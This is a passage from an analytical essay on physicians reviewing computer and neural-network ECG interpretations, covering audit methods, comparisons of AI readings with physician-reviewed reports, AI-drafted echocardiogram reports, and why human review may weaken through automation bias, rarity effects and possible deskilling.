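The most direct way to distinguish between these explanations is to have an expert read the tracings from a random sample of the reports that physicians signed unchanged, without seeing the machine's statements or the signed reports. In the table's first row, none of the unchanged reports is wrong. In the second row, 12 of every 82 are wrong, so a sample of 100 should contain about 15 errors. An expert could read that many tracings in an afternoon, and the results would distinguish the two hospitals.

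Rereading a sample of the edited reports too would give all three unknowns. Suppose a hospital edits 18% of its reports, and the expert finds that 70% of the edits corrected a real error and that 5% of the unchanged reports are wrong. Corrected errors then make up 12.6% of all reports (70% of 18%) and uncorrected ones 4.1% (5% of 82%). The machine was therefore wrong on 16.7% of reports, and the physicians corrected 75% of its errors and needlessly edited 6.5% of the reports that were right. This assumes that every edit to a wrong report corrected it. The fellows in Brno often replaced a wrong suggestion with another wrong answer, so a careful audit would count such edits separately.

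An audit by a single expert would overstate the errors, because experts disagree. In *CODE-II*, Abreu, Paixão and colleagues (2026) had several cardiologists classify 8,475 Brazilian ECGs using 66 diagnostic labels. All the reviewers chose identical labels for 74.4% of the ECGs. The problem is smaller if two experts read each ECG independently and a third decides when they differ. Limiting the audit to errors that would change treatment also helps.

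A Dutch study of general practitioners' readings, *Interpretations of and management actions following ECGs in programmatic cardiovascular care*, came close to this design. A GP with ECG expertise and a cardiologist each read the tracings before seeing the original interpretation, and another expert GP settled their disagreements. The experts reviewed all 265 ECGs that the practitioners had called abnormal but only 35 of the 587 that they had called normal. An audit of nominal review needs to focus on the reports that nobody flagged, because those include the errors that slipped through. Even if reviewers found no errors in 35 tracings, the true error rate could still be 8% or 9%.

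The companion study, *Interpretations of and management actions following electrocardiograms in symptomatic patients*, shows why disputed readings and their consequences should be counted separately. The panel disagreed with the practitioner's reading of 43 of 265 ECGs (16.2%), but it disputed both the reading and what the practitioner had done for the patient in only 15 cases.

Like Poon's audit, *Assessment of real-time electrocardiogram effects on interpretation quality by emergency physicians* consulted another expert only when the first two readings differed. An emergency physician and then a cardiologist read 905 ECGs, and nobody rechecked the 705 (78%) that they read similarly.

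Some services check their readers. The Telehealth Network of Minas Gerais in Brazil, where cardiologists report ECGs sent from distant clinics, has regular quality audits, according to Marcolino, Paixão and colleagues (2022) in *A Nationwide Service of Tele-Electrocardiography*. *QT Assessment in Early Drug Development* recommends that laboratories reading ECGs for drug trials hide the treatment, the time and the patient's identity from readers, and regularly tabulate how much readers differ from one another and from their own earlier readings. The 2023 study in which an electrophysiologist reread confirmed emergency department reports is nearer to what a hospital needs, but it did not separate the reports that physicians had edited from those they had signed without changes. No ECG service seems to have published an error rate for its unedited reports alone.

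### Planting errors

A hospital could also measure the correction rate directly by slipping tracings with deliberately wrong statements into the reading queue. If the cardiologists correct 30 of 50, their correction rate is about 60%, give or take 14 points. Because the hospital already knows the right answers, it doesn't need a panel to reread hundreds of routine reports. The method also tests the cardiologists under normal working conditions.

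The planted tracings must belong to fictitious patients, or the hospital must withdraw the reports before anyone can act on them. The errors should also be ones the software really makes, such as a missed pacemaker or flutter labelled as sinus tachycardia (a fast sinus rhythm), because crude errors would make the readers seem better than they are. Readers who know about the scheme will probably look harder, which makes the measurement somewhat less reliable, though a hospital might welcome the extra care.

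No ECG service appears to have published such a test. The nearest equivalent is *pECGreview*, a web-based training program in which fellows, trainees and faculty in children's cardiology interpret ECGs and assessors score their answers. Of 1,460 interpretations by 192 people, 12.3% missed a major abnormality or reported one that wasn't there. People who log in to a training site expect to be tested, so the result reflects their skill but is weak evidence of how closely they would read an ECG after dozens of others in the same afternoon.

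### Timing the readers

Reading time is the easiest of these measures to collect, because the software can record when a physician opens a tracing and when she signs it. It is also the easiest to misuse, because a short reading time can reflect skill rather than carelessness. In the eye-tracking experiment *Tracing Visual Expertise in ECG Interpretation*, experts read ECGs significantly faster and more accurately than residents because they spent less time on irrelevant parts of the tracing. Grauer's two or three seconds may be enough to check a normal ECG properly when he is the reader.

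Slow reports are ambiguous as well. *Evaluation of AI-enhanced tele-ECG response time and diagnosis* gives a median reporting time of 375 seconds for heart attacks with ST elevation, in a Brazilian service whose average reporting time was low. The researchers attribute the delay to cardiologists discussing other possible diagnoses before committing scarce catheterisation facilities. At another service, a similar figure might mean the tracing waited in a queue. A useful log would therefore record how long a tracing is open on the screen as well as the time from arrival to report.

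Where no such log exists, the number of reports per physician limits the average time spent on each. The Minas Gerais network issues more than 8,000 reports a day and has over 40 cardiologists, according to Abreu and colleagues. If all of them work an eight-hour day without breaks, each reads roughly 200 ECGs and has less than two and a half minutes for each one. The average is lower if some cardiologists are off. Half of the network's ECGs are normal, so cardiologists can look properly at the difficult ones if they spend less time on the normal ones.

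Abreu and colleagues also scored each cardiologist against the group's final labels. The busiest reviewer, who read 8,368 of the 8,475 test ECGs, scored 0.869 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, compared with an average of 0.966 among the 20 who read at least 100. They suggest workload as one reason. But this reviewer also saw nearly every rare diagnosis in the set, and each reviewer's votes helped decide the final labels, so the comparison is weak evidence that reading more ECGs makes a cardiologist less accurate.

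Insurance claims allow a similar calculation. The Maryland Health Care Commission's *Potentially Misvalued Codes* (2026), a letter to the agency that runs Medicare, multiplied the number of services each physician billed in a day by the official time for each service. For one common examination of tissue under the microscope, the total exceeded 24 hours on 587 occasions. The official time for that examination was 25 minutes, but an earlier study had measured a median of two minutes. The letter does not cover ECG readings, but the same method would work for them. An impossible total would show that the official time is too long, but not whether the readings were careless.

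The most informative comparison is between different types of tracing in one reader's log. Suppose a cardiologist takes a median of four seconds to sign a normal tracing and 30 seconds to sign a paced one. He is probably using the machine's statement to sort his work, then checking the types of tracing it often misreads. If he takes four seconds on both, he is unlikely to be looking for fibrillation behind the paced beats. A hospital that suspects this could draw its sample for blind rereading from the paced tracings he signed fastest.

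## Neural networks compared with machine readings that physicians had reviewed

So far, the correction rates have come mostly from physicians reviewing the readings of conventional algorithms. Neural networks usually read ECGs better than those algorithms. Researchers have compared the networks with conventional algorithms' readings that a physician had reviewed, but have hardly tested whether physicians improve a network's own readings.

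### Learning from confirmed reports

A neural network computes a probability for each diagnosis from a tracing's voltages, using a very large number of adjustable values rather than written criteria. During training, a program compares these probabilities with the tracing's label, the diagnosis people have given it, and adjusts the values slightly to bring the probabilities closer to the label. After a million or more tracings, the network has in effect formed its own criteria.

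In *A comprehensive artificial intelligence–enabled electrocardiogram interpretation program* (2020), Kashou, Ko and colleagues trained a network at the Mayo Clinic to recognise 66 diagnoses. They had 2,499,522 ECGs from 720,978 patients, too many to reread, so they used the diagnoses in the final reports as labels. GE's program had read each tracing first, then a technician reviewed it and a cardiologist confirmed the report. If the program made a mistake that both people missed, the network learned it as a correct answer. Kashou and colleagues acknowledge this problem but think the size of the dataset may limit it.

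A larger training set helps only with errors that reviewers usually correct. Suppose the old program prints "atrial fibrillation" on 1,000 similar tracings of sinus rhythm with premature beats, and reviewers correct 750 of them. A network trained on these tracings gets the wrong label for a quarter of them. If it can't distinguish that quarter from the rest, it will give them all a 25% probability of fibrillation. With a cutoff of 50%, it will label them all sinus rhythm, which makes it more accurate than its training labels. But if reviewers correct only 250, the network will learn to label all 1,000 as fibrillation, and adding more tracings of the same kind won't help.

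Kashou and colleagues tested the network on another 499,917 tracings, again judging it against confirmed reports, so an error it had learned from such reports counted as correct. The area under the curve was at least 0.98 for 62 of the 66 diagnoses. This is the chance that the network gives a higher probability to a random tracing with the diagnosis than to one without it. The measure makes performance on rare diagnoses look better than it is. For multifocal atrial tachycardia, a fast rhythm from several sites in the atria, it was 0.997, but the average precision, roughly the positive predictive value averaged over different cutoffs, was only 0.28. For ventricular pacemakers, the average precision was 0.92, so the network mostly agreed with the confirmed reports on a kind of tracing conventional programs often misread.

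Labels can also come from a test other than the ECG. In *Cardiac MRI-informed electrocardiography enables biologically grounded cardiomyopathy detection*, the network first learned from 45,241 ECGs paired with MRI scans of the heart, which don't depend on anyone's reading of the ECG. This approach suits diseases of the heart muscle, but most rhythms have no such test, so networks that classify rhythms have to learn from people's readings.

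### Where the older program failed

*A deep neural network for 12-lead electrocardiogram interpretation outperforms a conventional algorithm* (Smith, Rapin and colleagues, 2019) provides the sharpest contrast between a network and a reviewed report. Its lead author, Stephen Smith, is the emergency physician who objects to letting "normal" ECGs wait. His co-authors included employees of Cardiologs, which makes the network.

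The study used 24,123 consecutive ECGs recorded over six months. Veritas, the conventional program described in Baxter's manual, had read them all, and physicians had reviewed its reports. The researchers then ran the network on the same ECGs. At least one of the two programs diagnosed atrial fibrillation in 858 of them, and the researchers compared the readings of a random 500 of these with an expert interpretation.

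On those 500, the network was right about fibrillation 91.2% of the time, Veritas 80.2%, and Veritas with physician review 90.0%. Where Veritas was wrong, however, the reviewed reading was right in only 62% of cases, and the network in 90%. The paper's full title says that the network outperforms the physician overread as well as the algorithm, but this is true only of the tracings that Veritas misread. Subtracting them from the totals gives the opposite result for the rest:

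| | ECGs | Network right | Veritas with physician review right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veritas wrong | 99 | 89 (90%) | 61 (62%) |
| Veritas right | 401 | 367 (92%) | 389 (97%) |
| All | 500 | 456 (91.2%) | 450 (90.0%) |

Comparing the two only on tracings that the older program misread puts the reviewed reading at a disadvantage, because the physicians started from a wrong statement and the network did not. A comparison on only the network's 44 failures would favour the physicians, who were right on at least half of them. Over all 500 tracings, the network was right on only six more than the physicians, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

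The 62% is still useful as a correction rate, and it falls between the 53% for primary care physicians in Sweden and the 72% for overreading cardiologists. The counts imply that at least two-thirds of Veritas's errors were false reports of fibrillation, the kind of error the chart reviews studied. Physicians left about 38 of the 99 errors in place, and the network read at least 28 of those 38 correctly. A hospital could therefore use a network to check signed reports and send the disagreements to another reader.

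Because every tracing in this sample had a report of fibrillation from at least one program, the sample contains no cases that both programs missed. Smith and colleagues looked for such cases in a separate set of 1,473 random ECGs, which experts had read without seeing the programs' output. Of the 39 patients with fibrillation, the network found 92% and Veritas 87%, a difference of two patients. Specificity was 99.5% for the network and 98.7% for Veritas, which means about 7 and 19 false alarms, respectively. A printed "atrial fibrillation" would have been right about 84% of the time with the network and 64% with Veritas. The researchers reported no results for physician review on this set.

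### The Mayo comparison

The Mayo group compared its network with reviewed reports across the whole range of diagnoses. In *An artificial intelligence–enabled ECG algorithm for comprehensive ECG interpretation* (2021), Kashou, Mulpuru and colleagues randomly chose 500 ECGs that they had not used to develop the network. Each ECG had an interpretation from GE's program, one from the network, and a final report by a cardiologist who could see the patient's clinical information. Three electrophysiologists rated the interpretations without knowing where each came from.

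| Average of the three experts | GE program | Network | Physician-confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 63.9% | 70.5% | 74.5% |
| Needed minor edits | 22.7% | 21.3% | 19.5% |
| Needed major edits | 13.5% | 8.2% | 6.0% |

The experts read only 295 of the 500 tracings. The three interpretations of the other 205 were identical, and the researchers counted them as ideal without anyone checking them. This doesn't affect the differences between the columns, but it may make all three look better than they were. It also hides any error that the GE program made, the cardiologist accepted and the network had learned to repeat. On the 295 tracings the experts read, 22.8% of the GE program's interpretations needed major edits, compared with 13.9% of the network's and 10.2% of the confirmed reports.

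Physician-confirmed reports needed major edits 55% less often than the GE program's readings, and the network's readings needed them 39% less often with no physician involved. Both were clearly better than the GE program, but the difference between the network's readings and the confirmed reports was not statistically significant after adjustment for multiple comparisons (p = 0.074). One of the three experts rated slightly more of the network's readings as ideal than of the confirmed reports.

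The experts agreed with one another least about the confirmed reports, scoring 0.22 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, so it is hard to know how many of the 6.0% were real mistakes. The experts had no clinical information and may have marked down changes that a cardiologist had made for good reasons. They were also strict about wording. For example, calling a right bundle branch block a "bundle branch block" required a major edit. The network had learned from reports by the same hospital's cardiologists, which probably gave it an advantage in wording over the GE program.

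The Mayo Clinic paid for the study, and both the clinic and several of the researchers had patents or possible royalties from ECG software. The result doesn't obviously favour them, since the confirmed reports did better.

Neither Smith's study nor this one had physicians review the network's readings. If review removed 55% of the network's major errors too, 3.7% of its reports would still need major edits. But the network's errors may be harder to spot than the old program's, and physicians could also introduce new ones.

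### Networks against unaided readers

In many published comparisons of neural networks with physicians, the physicians read the ECGs without seeing a computer's interpretation. *Artificial intelligence-enabled electrocardiography from scientific research to clinical application*, a 2025 review, tabulates several of these comparisons and finds that the networks consistently had higher sensitivity and specificity than the physicians. Another review, *Artificial intelligence-powered advancements in atrial fibrillation diagnostics*, describes one such comparison, published by Zhu and colleagues in 2020. Their network read 658 of 828 ECGs correctly (80%), while physicians with more than 12 years' experience averaged 621 (75%).

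These results matter for clinics without a specialist or a machine reading. They are less informative about hospitals, where nearly every tracing comes with a printed interpretation that, on average, makes readers more accurate.

Some comparisons also use far fewer ECGs than they appear to. In *Performance of an artificial intelligence-powered smartphone application in the UK clinical settings*, the PMcardio app, which also reread the Swedish ECGs, scored 76 out of 76 on each of eight types of ECG. British health professionals' scores ranged from 38.2% for a blocked left main coronary artery to 92.1% for a heart attack at the front of the heart. The table suggests that 76 people read the same eight tracings. If so, the app's 608 correct answers come from only eight different ECGs, and a perfect score on eight is compatible with a true error rate of about 30%.

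Networks can also do badly on patients unlike those they were trained on. *Evaluation of artificial intelligence-based electrocardiogram analysis tools in patients with hypertrophic cardiomyopathy* (2026) covered 681 people with a disease that thickens the heart muscle and distorts the ECG. Of these patients, 24.8% had atrial fibrillation, but the AI reported it in only 4.3%. When it did report fibrillation, it was right 96.6% of the time.

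By these figures, the AI found about one in six cases of fibrillation. The paper's statistic for agreement between the AI and the manual readings implies closer to three in ten, perhaps because some patients had fibrillation at other times but not on the tracing. The AI also gave no abnormal diagnosis to 82.2% of the patients, although 74% had inverted T waves. A physician who trusted this tool because of its few false alarms would miss a lot of disease.

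### Recordings that last for weeks

A ten-second ECG often misses a rhythm that comes and goes, so some patients wear a recorder for days or weeks. At 72 beats a minute, two weeks contain about 1.45 million beats, far more than a physician can read. Typically, software marks suspicious stretches, a technician checks them and chooses excerpts, and a physician confirms a report based on those excerpts. A network accurate enough to replace the technician could send its report straight to the physician.

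The physician could then correct false alarms but not missed episodes. If the network labels noise as fibrillation, the physician can see the excerpt in the report and reject the finding. The report contains no excerpt of an episode the network misses. Suppose 50 of 1,000 patients have a serious rhythm disturbance and the network detects 45. The other five will remain undiagnosed even if the physician reads every excerpt correctly.

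For this use, a network that misses very few episodes makes sense, even if it raises more false alarms. The same limit applies when a technician chooses the excerpts, so the network should be judged by whether it misses fewer episodes than the technician does. Retrospective accuracy studies such as Sedha, Lipponen and colleagues (2026), *Deep Neural Networks for Automatic Atrial Fibrillation Detection Using Long-Term Ambulatory Electrocardiography*, can measure how many episodes a network misses. To measure how well physicians handle its false alarms, researchers must give them the network's reports to confirm.

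In one study, cardiologists read shorter recordings from watches and pocket devices better than a network did. *Reducing the burden of inconclusive smart device single-lead ECG tracings* tested four devices with 206 tracings each, using a twelve-lead ECG as the standard.

| Reader | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers' algorithms | 67–82% | 77–83% |
| New AI algorithm | 86–91% | 94–97% |
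| Three cardiologists | 98% | 97% |

The cardiologists missed about 2% of cases and the AI missed 9% to 14%, so review by similar readers could catch many of the cases the AI misses. But these cardiologists were reading for a study, and cardiologists with thousands of such tracings to confirm might not do as well.

### AI drafts in heart ultrasound

In AI ECHO INSIGHT, a recent trial at Kaiser Permanente in Northern California, cardiologists finalised draft reports on echocardiograms (ultrasound scans of the heart) without knowing whether an AI or a person had written them. Buzby (2026) reports in *AI-interpreted echocardiograms comparable to human reports, may halve reading time* that the cardiologists could not tell the difference.

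*AI may help cardiologists review echocardiogram reports faster* (O'Sullivan, 2026) gives the main results, which the researchers presented in November 2026. The cardiologists made substantial changes to 50.6% of the AI drafts and 49.7% of the human drafts, which met the trial's criterion for treating the AI as comparable. They averaged 4.6 minutes on each AI draft, compared with 8.5 minutes to produce a report without AI.

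The trial's registration, reproduced by Syfrah (2025), defines a draft as accurate if the reviewing cardiologist left it substantially unchanged. The trial therefore measured how often reviewers substantially edited the drafts, and any error they accepted counted as a correct reading. Blinding is a strength because it kept the cardiologists from treating the AI drafts with more or less suspicion than the others, but the AI's errors could still have been harder to notice. If reviewers caught 90% of the faulty human drafts but only 75% of the faulty AI ones, equal edit rates would mean that the AI drafts were wrong 20% more often.

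The edit rate also depends heavily on what counts as a change. O'Sullivan quotes Rigved Tadwalkar, a cardiologist who was not involved in the trial, as telling *Medical News Today* that a change to any one of 15 items counted as substantial, even a one-grade difference in how badly a valve leaked. Cardiovascular Business' *Cardiologists find AI to be more accurate than sonographers at interpreting echocardiograms* describes an earlier blinded trial in which cardiologists corrected 16.8% of the AI's assessments and 27.2% of those by sonographers, the technicians who perform the scans. David Ouyang was a senior researcher on both trials.

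The human figure of 49.7% combines drafts by sonographers with drafts by cardiologists. Tadwalkar said the AI did about as well as the sonographers but not as well as the cardiologists. It was better at judging the heart's pumping function and worse at judging aortic stenosis, a narrowing of the aortic valve. Underestimating the narrowing can delay a valve replacement, so that error matters far more than most of the changes that counted equally with it.

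Most of the time saving disappears when the AI is compared with ordinary practice, where a sonographer usually prepares the draft. Cardiologists took an average of 274 seconds to review an AI draft and 282 seconds for a sonographer's. The AI could also save the sonographer the work of writing the draft.

### Language models, clearance and payment

The version of the Mayo network in the 2021 comparison wrote its reports somewhat like a language model. One part extracted features from the voltages, and another turned them into a sequence of diagnostic phrases, choosing each phrase based on the earlier ones. The network also learned to write "possible" and "cannot rule out". Kashou and colleagues note that these words cannot come from the ECG signal, so the network had to learn them from the context in which cardiologists used them. A physician who reads "possible" as the network's own measure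 of doubt could be misled.

Unlike specialist models, general-purpose language models were not built to read ECGs. Ouyang (2026), in *Five claims about echocardiography AI that will be true by 2030*, wrote in September that they were still not very good with medical images, but predicted that by 2030 one would match or beat specialist models on most image tasks. He thinks the main obstacle is that the leading AI companies have not made this a priority, partly because good labels are hard to obtain and partly because a product falls under the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) rules for medical software if its developer claims it works well on medical images. A physician can still show an ECG to a chatbot whose developer makes no such claim, and the hospital may have no record of it.

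The FDA has cleared some specialised networks, including Bunkerhill's ECG-EF, which uses an ordinary twelve-lead ECG to detect weak pumping by the left ventricle. Physicians normally diagnose this condition by ultrasound. According to DAIC's *HeartSciences Launches New Version of MyoVista Insights with AI-ECG* (2026), a company announcement, Medicare pays hospitals about $136 for an outpatient assessment with an "assistive" algorithm of this kind. It pays about $8 for a physician to read an ordinary ECG in a doctor's office, although the two payments cover different services.

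"Assistive" means that a clinician still makes the diagnosis. On its face, the overreading rule in the 2007 American joint statement by Kligfield and colleagues also covers networks developed later. Consumer watches, however, already show the wearer a rhythm label with no physician involved.

Ultrasound companies are also testing selective review. In a study of 496 patients, summarised in DAIC's *Peer-Reviewed Study* (2026), students with four hours' training scanned hearts with the help of software from UltraSight. An AI interpreted the scans, and a physician reviewed only the 15.1% that were abnormal or uninterpretable. This saves most of the physician's time, but nobody checks the scans that the AI called normal for disease. Letting "normal" ECGs skip review involves the same trade-off, except that no one reads the normal ultrasound scans later.

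### When review adds accuracy

Reviewing a reading improves accuracy only if the physician corrects more readings than she spoils. Let *m* be the share of machine readings that are wrong and *c* the share of those that she corrects, as before, and let *s* be the share of correct readings that she changes to wrong ones. Accuracy then changes by

*mc* − (1 − *m*)*s*

In Smith's 500 tracings, Veritas was wrong on 19.8%. Physicians corrected 62% of its errors but changed about 3% of its correct readings (12 of 401) to incorrect ones. The formula gives a gain of about 10 percentage points, which matches the rise in accuracy from 80.2% to 90.0%.

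If physicians had corrected and spoiled the network's readings at the same rates, their review would have raised its accuracy from 91.2% to about 94%. The gain shrinks as the machine improves and reaches zero when the machine misreads *s* / (*c* + *s*), or 4.6%, of tracings. Review would lower the accuracy of a network that was right 98% of the time to about 96%. Physicians might well overrule a better machine less often, which would spoil fewer correct readings, but they might also correct fewer of its errors.

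EchoNext is a network that uses ECGs to detect structural heart disease, such as faulty valves. AJMC's *AI enhanced ECG expanding access and reducing costs for patients* reports that in one experiment the network was right 77.3% of the time on its own, while cardiologists who saw its output were right 69.2% of the time. The cardiologists did better with the output than without it, but they would have scored about eight percentage points higher if they had always accepted the network's answer.

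This result may not apply to rhythm diagnoses. Structural disease leaves only indirect signs on an ECG, so the cardiologists had little basis for deciding when to overrule the network, whereas a cardiologist who suspects a false reading of atrial fibrillation can look for P waves.

Most reader studies don't make this comparison. In the experiment on cardiomyopathy, six cardiologists' average sensitivity rose by 10.9 percentage points and their specificity by 5.6 when they used the network. That shows the network helped them, but not whether their final answers were better than the network's own.

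To find out, researchers would need to score three readings of the same tracings: the network's, the physician's unaided one, and the network's after physician review. Experts who had seen none of these readings would have to supply the correct answers. For some patients, pacemaker recordings are a better standard, because many pacemakers record atrial activity directly, which can settle whether a patient with a paced rhythm was also in atrial fibrillation.

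Such a study would have to be large. If physicians corrected 2.5% of the readings but changed 3.5% from right to wrong, researchers would need about 4,700 tracings for an 80% chance of detecting the net one-point loss in accuracy. With 500 tracings, the number in both Smith's main sample and the Mayo comparison, they could reliably detect only differences of about three points or more.

Researchers should also give some reviewers the patient's chart and withhold it from others. If review improved the network's readings only when the physician had the chart, the ordering physician would be a better reviewer than a cardiologist working through a queue. They should also count dangerous errors separately. Most patients would want a physician's review if it caught one complete heart block, even if she also introduced ten harmless errors about conduction and so made the readings less accurate overall.

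## Why review can weaken while the rule stays in force

Suppose a hospital finds that its cardiologists correct 72% of the machine's errors. That is a low rate for a safeguard, but it doesn't show whether the department did better ten years ago. Most of the ECG evidence has the same limitation because researchers measured the correction rate only once. At least five explanations for a low rate are plausible, and only some of them also predict a decline.

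| Explanation | Where the correction rate should be lowest | Does it predict a decline? |
|---|---|---|
| Errors are rare, so readers stop expecting them | Where the software is most accurate | Yes, as the software improves |
| Reviewers don't know the patient | In remote overreading | Only if review moves further from the bedside |
| Readers have too little time | In long queues and late in a shift | Only if each reader gets more tracings |
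| Skill fades because the machine answers first | Among readers who have always had a printout | Yes, over years of use |
| The signature is useful even without a check | Where nobody audits the reports | It permits a decline but doesn't cause one |

### When errors become rare

People miss targets more often when targets are rare. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* summarises an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which participants missed 7% of targets when a target was present in 50% of trials, 16% when it was present in 10%, and 30% when it was present in 1%. One proposed cause is motor error, in which people used to answering "absent" do so by mistake. A cardiologist who has just confirmed forty correct reports could similarly confirm an incorrect one by mistake.

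The effect also occurs among specialists at work. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's ordinary breast screening caseload, spread over nine months so that cancer stayed rare. Six radiologists later read all 100 cases in a setting where cancer was common. Radiologists missed a much higher percentage of the cancers in routine work than in the later reading.

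Neither experiment involved ECGs, but Wolfe's figures can illustrate how the effect might change overreading. If the software misreads 100 of 1,000 tracings and readers miss 16% of the errors, they correct 84 and leave 16. If better software misreads only ten and readers miss 30%, they correct seven and leave three. Patients are better off with the better software, even though readers correct 70% of its errors instead of 84%. The hospital still pays for 1,000 overreads, which now remove seven errors instead of 84.

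Research on automation describes a related problem called complacency, in which people check a system less because they trust it. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed experiments, many of them outside medicine. They found that complacency arises when other tasks compete for the operator's attention, that it affects both experts and novices, and that simple practice does not eliminate it. They also concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* (2019) adds that people are least likely to catch errors when the system has generally been reliable and they are at the end of a shift. It also reports that automation bias is strongest when the machine labels a case normal, which is a concern for ECGs labelled "normal".

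Readers can also come to depend on the machine to point out findings. *Augmentation or erosion* describes an experiment in which ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. On the cancers that the AI missed, their median sensitivity was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. The researchers had deliberately included many AI errors, so the size of the drop may differ in a clinic. But physicians could similarly overlook a pacemaker that ECG software omits from its report.

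The ECG evidence fits the rarity explanation but does not test it well. In the Swedish health centres, 9% of the machine's fibrillation and flutter statements were false, and physicians corrected 53% of those. In the 2004 study by Bogun and colleagues, 19% of the fibrillation labels were false, and physicians corrected 76%. The correction rate was higher where errors were more common, as the explanation predicts, but the Swedish readers were primary care physicians, who may be less skilled at reading rhythms. A comparison within the Swedish data would be fairer. The software there was wrong on a third of its flutter statements and only 7% of its fibrillation statements, so if physicians miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, they should have corrected more of the flutter errors, proportionally, than of the fibrillation errors.

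*Will You Tell Them When They Are Wrong?* argues that more accurate software may increase automation bias, because people rely more on a system that seems reliable. This is plausible, but the reports would get worse only if the correction rate fell faster than the number of errors.

### Missing context and missing time

The main evidence for the context explanation is that cardiologists who had ordered the ECG corrected 94% of the errors, while overreading cardiologists corrected 72%. Missing context explains a low correction rate better than a falling one, because some reviewers had never met the patient even in the 1970s, when Telemed was selling physicians' overreads by telephone. For missing context to cause a decline, hospitals would have to be moving more of their review away from the bedside, which some may have done as they centralised their ECG databases.

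Lack of time could cause a decline more easily. In Brailer's trial, cardiologists read ECGs 28% faster with the machine's interpretation. If a department responds by giving each reader more tracings, its readers will have to keep up that pace on the difficult ones too. Readers may also be doing other work at the same time, as when an emergency physician interrupts one patient's care to glance at another's ECG. Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency when people were handling several tasks at once.

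Less reading time doesn't always produce worse results. *Augmentation or erosion* reports on a Swedish trial of 105,934 women that compared AI-supported mammogram reading with the standard reading by two people. AI support cut the reading workload by 44%, and cancer detection rose from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women. Cancers that surfaced between screening rounds were no more common (1.55 per 1,000 with AI and 1.76 without). The trial measured the combined performance of people and software, not how often the radiologists corrected the AI. But a hospital that cares about patients should prefer this outcome to poor software that radiologists often correct.

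### Whether skill fades

In a 2018 talk on the Brno experiment, Bond raised the possibility that ECG readers lose their skills as they come to depend on the machine, but the experiment didn't test this. The best recent evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a physician examines the bowel with a camera and AI can mark possible polyps on the screen.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres. The centres introduced AI in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. In the three months before, the endoscopists found at least one adenoma (a growth that can become cancer) in 28.4% of colonoscopies. In the three months after, they found at least one in 22.4% of the colonoscopies they did without AI.

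That drop is worrying, but there are serious alternatives to the explanation that skill faded. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out that the patients differed between the two periods and that the study did not report how long the endoscopists spent inspecting the bowel. Workload also rose. The study included 795 colonoscopies before the AI was introduced and 1,382 afterwards (648 without AI and 734 with it), a 74% increase even without counting the first 100 procedures at each centre after the introduction. The endoscopists may therefore have been hurrying.

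Even if the AI was responsible, three months is a short time for people with an average of almost 28 years' experience to lose a skill. They may instead have become less vigilant, which a department could perhaps reverse more quickly than a loss of skill.

Two later studies found no loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after the use of AI. The six experienced endoscopists found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of colonoscopies before the AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% after its removal. The seven less experienced endoscopists improved from 31.9% to 39.5% with the AI. Their rate after its removal was 36.3%, which was not significantly different from their starting rate after adjusting for differences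 between patients.

The Norwegian result doesn't quite contradict the Polish one. Budzyń and colleagues counted adenomas of any size. The number of advanced adenomas per colonoscopy barely changed, so the loss seems to have been in less serious growths. If these were mostly under 5 millimetres, the Norwegian study would have missed a similar loss.

The other study, by Okumura and colleagues, covered more than 4,700 colonoscopies at a single centre over three years. According to the editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025), endoscopists who already detected many adenomas got better even without the AI, and those who detected few neither improved nor declined. Some of the researchers had helped develop the AI. On balance, the colonoscopy evidence makes rapid, general loss of skill unlikely, but it is weak evidence about physicians who have used a machine for their whole careers.

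Most ECG readers are in that position, because carts have printed diagnoses since the 1980s. A hospital could turn off the printed diagnoses for a month to measure how well its physicians read unaided. But the test would not show whether they read worse than their predecessors did, or whether they would have been any better if they had never used the software.

### What would count as a decline

Published correction rates do not establish a decline, though a selective comparison can suggest one. The Swedish rate, published in 2019, is well below the one Bogun and colleagues found in 2004, but the Swedish readers worked in primary care, and the rate Bae and colleagues reported in 2012 was higher than either. None of these studies measured the same readers twice. The long series from Cedars-Sinai tracks edits, and its falling edit rate could have several causes.

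To demonstrate a decline, a hospital would need to measure the correction rate at least twice using the same method. It could do this now with old records if it has kept the tracings, the machine's statements and the signed reports. Experts would reread a random sample from, say, 2012 and another from 2023 without knowing the year or seeing either report. The hospital would need about 330 machine errors from each year to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the correction rate from 75% to 65%. If the software misreads 13% of tracings, the experts would have to reread about 2,500 tracings from each year to find that many errors.

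Even then, the correction rate could fall without any change in how physicians read. Suppose the old software makes 60 easy errors and 40 hard ones, and physicians correct 95% of the easy ones and 50% of the hard ones, or 77% overall. If a new version eliminates 50 of the easy errors, physicians who still correct each kind at the same rate will correct 59% of the errors that remain.

The hospital should therefore compare errors of the same kind, such as missed pacemakers, or plant an equally difficult set of wrong statements every few years.

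### What the signature is for

A signed report is useful even if the physician checked nothing. It identifies who is responsible, and in the United States it supports a claim for payment. The hospital and the insurer can benefit from the signature without knowing how often physicians correct the computer, so the rule can stay in force even if physicians stop checking.

Fear of a lawsuit doesn't necessarily make physicians more careful. *Augmentation or erosion* notes that a physician who follows a wrong recommendation may be liable for misdiagnosis, and that one who rejects a correct recommendation may be liable for ignoring available information. A physician in doubt may find it safer to agree with the machine, since only an edit leaves a visible disagreement in the record. This is a guess about motives that the edit logs can't confirm.

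The same review cites a September 2026 opinion article by Sokol, which reports that the body handling negligence claims for England's National Health Service had received its first claims naming AI as a possible factor. Sokol recommends that clinicians record why they accepted or rejected an AI's advice. This is sensible for a disputed diagnosis, but a physician confirming 200 ECGs a day would soon start entering a stock phrase as the reason.

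### Does a weak safeguard do harm?

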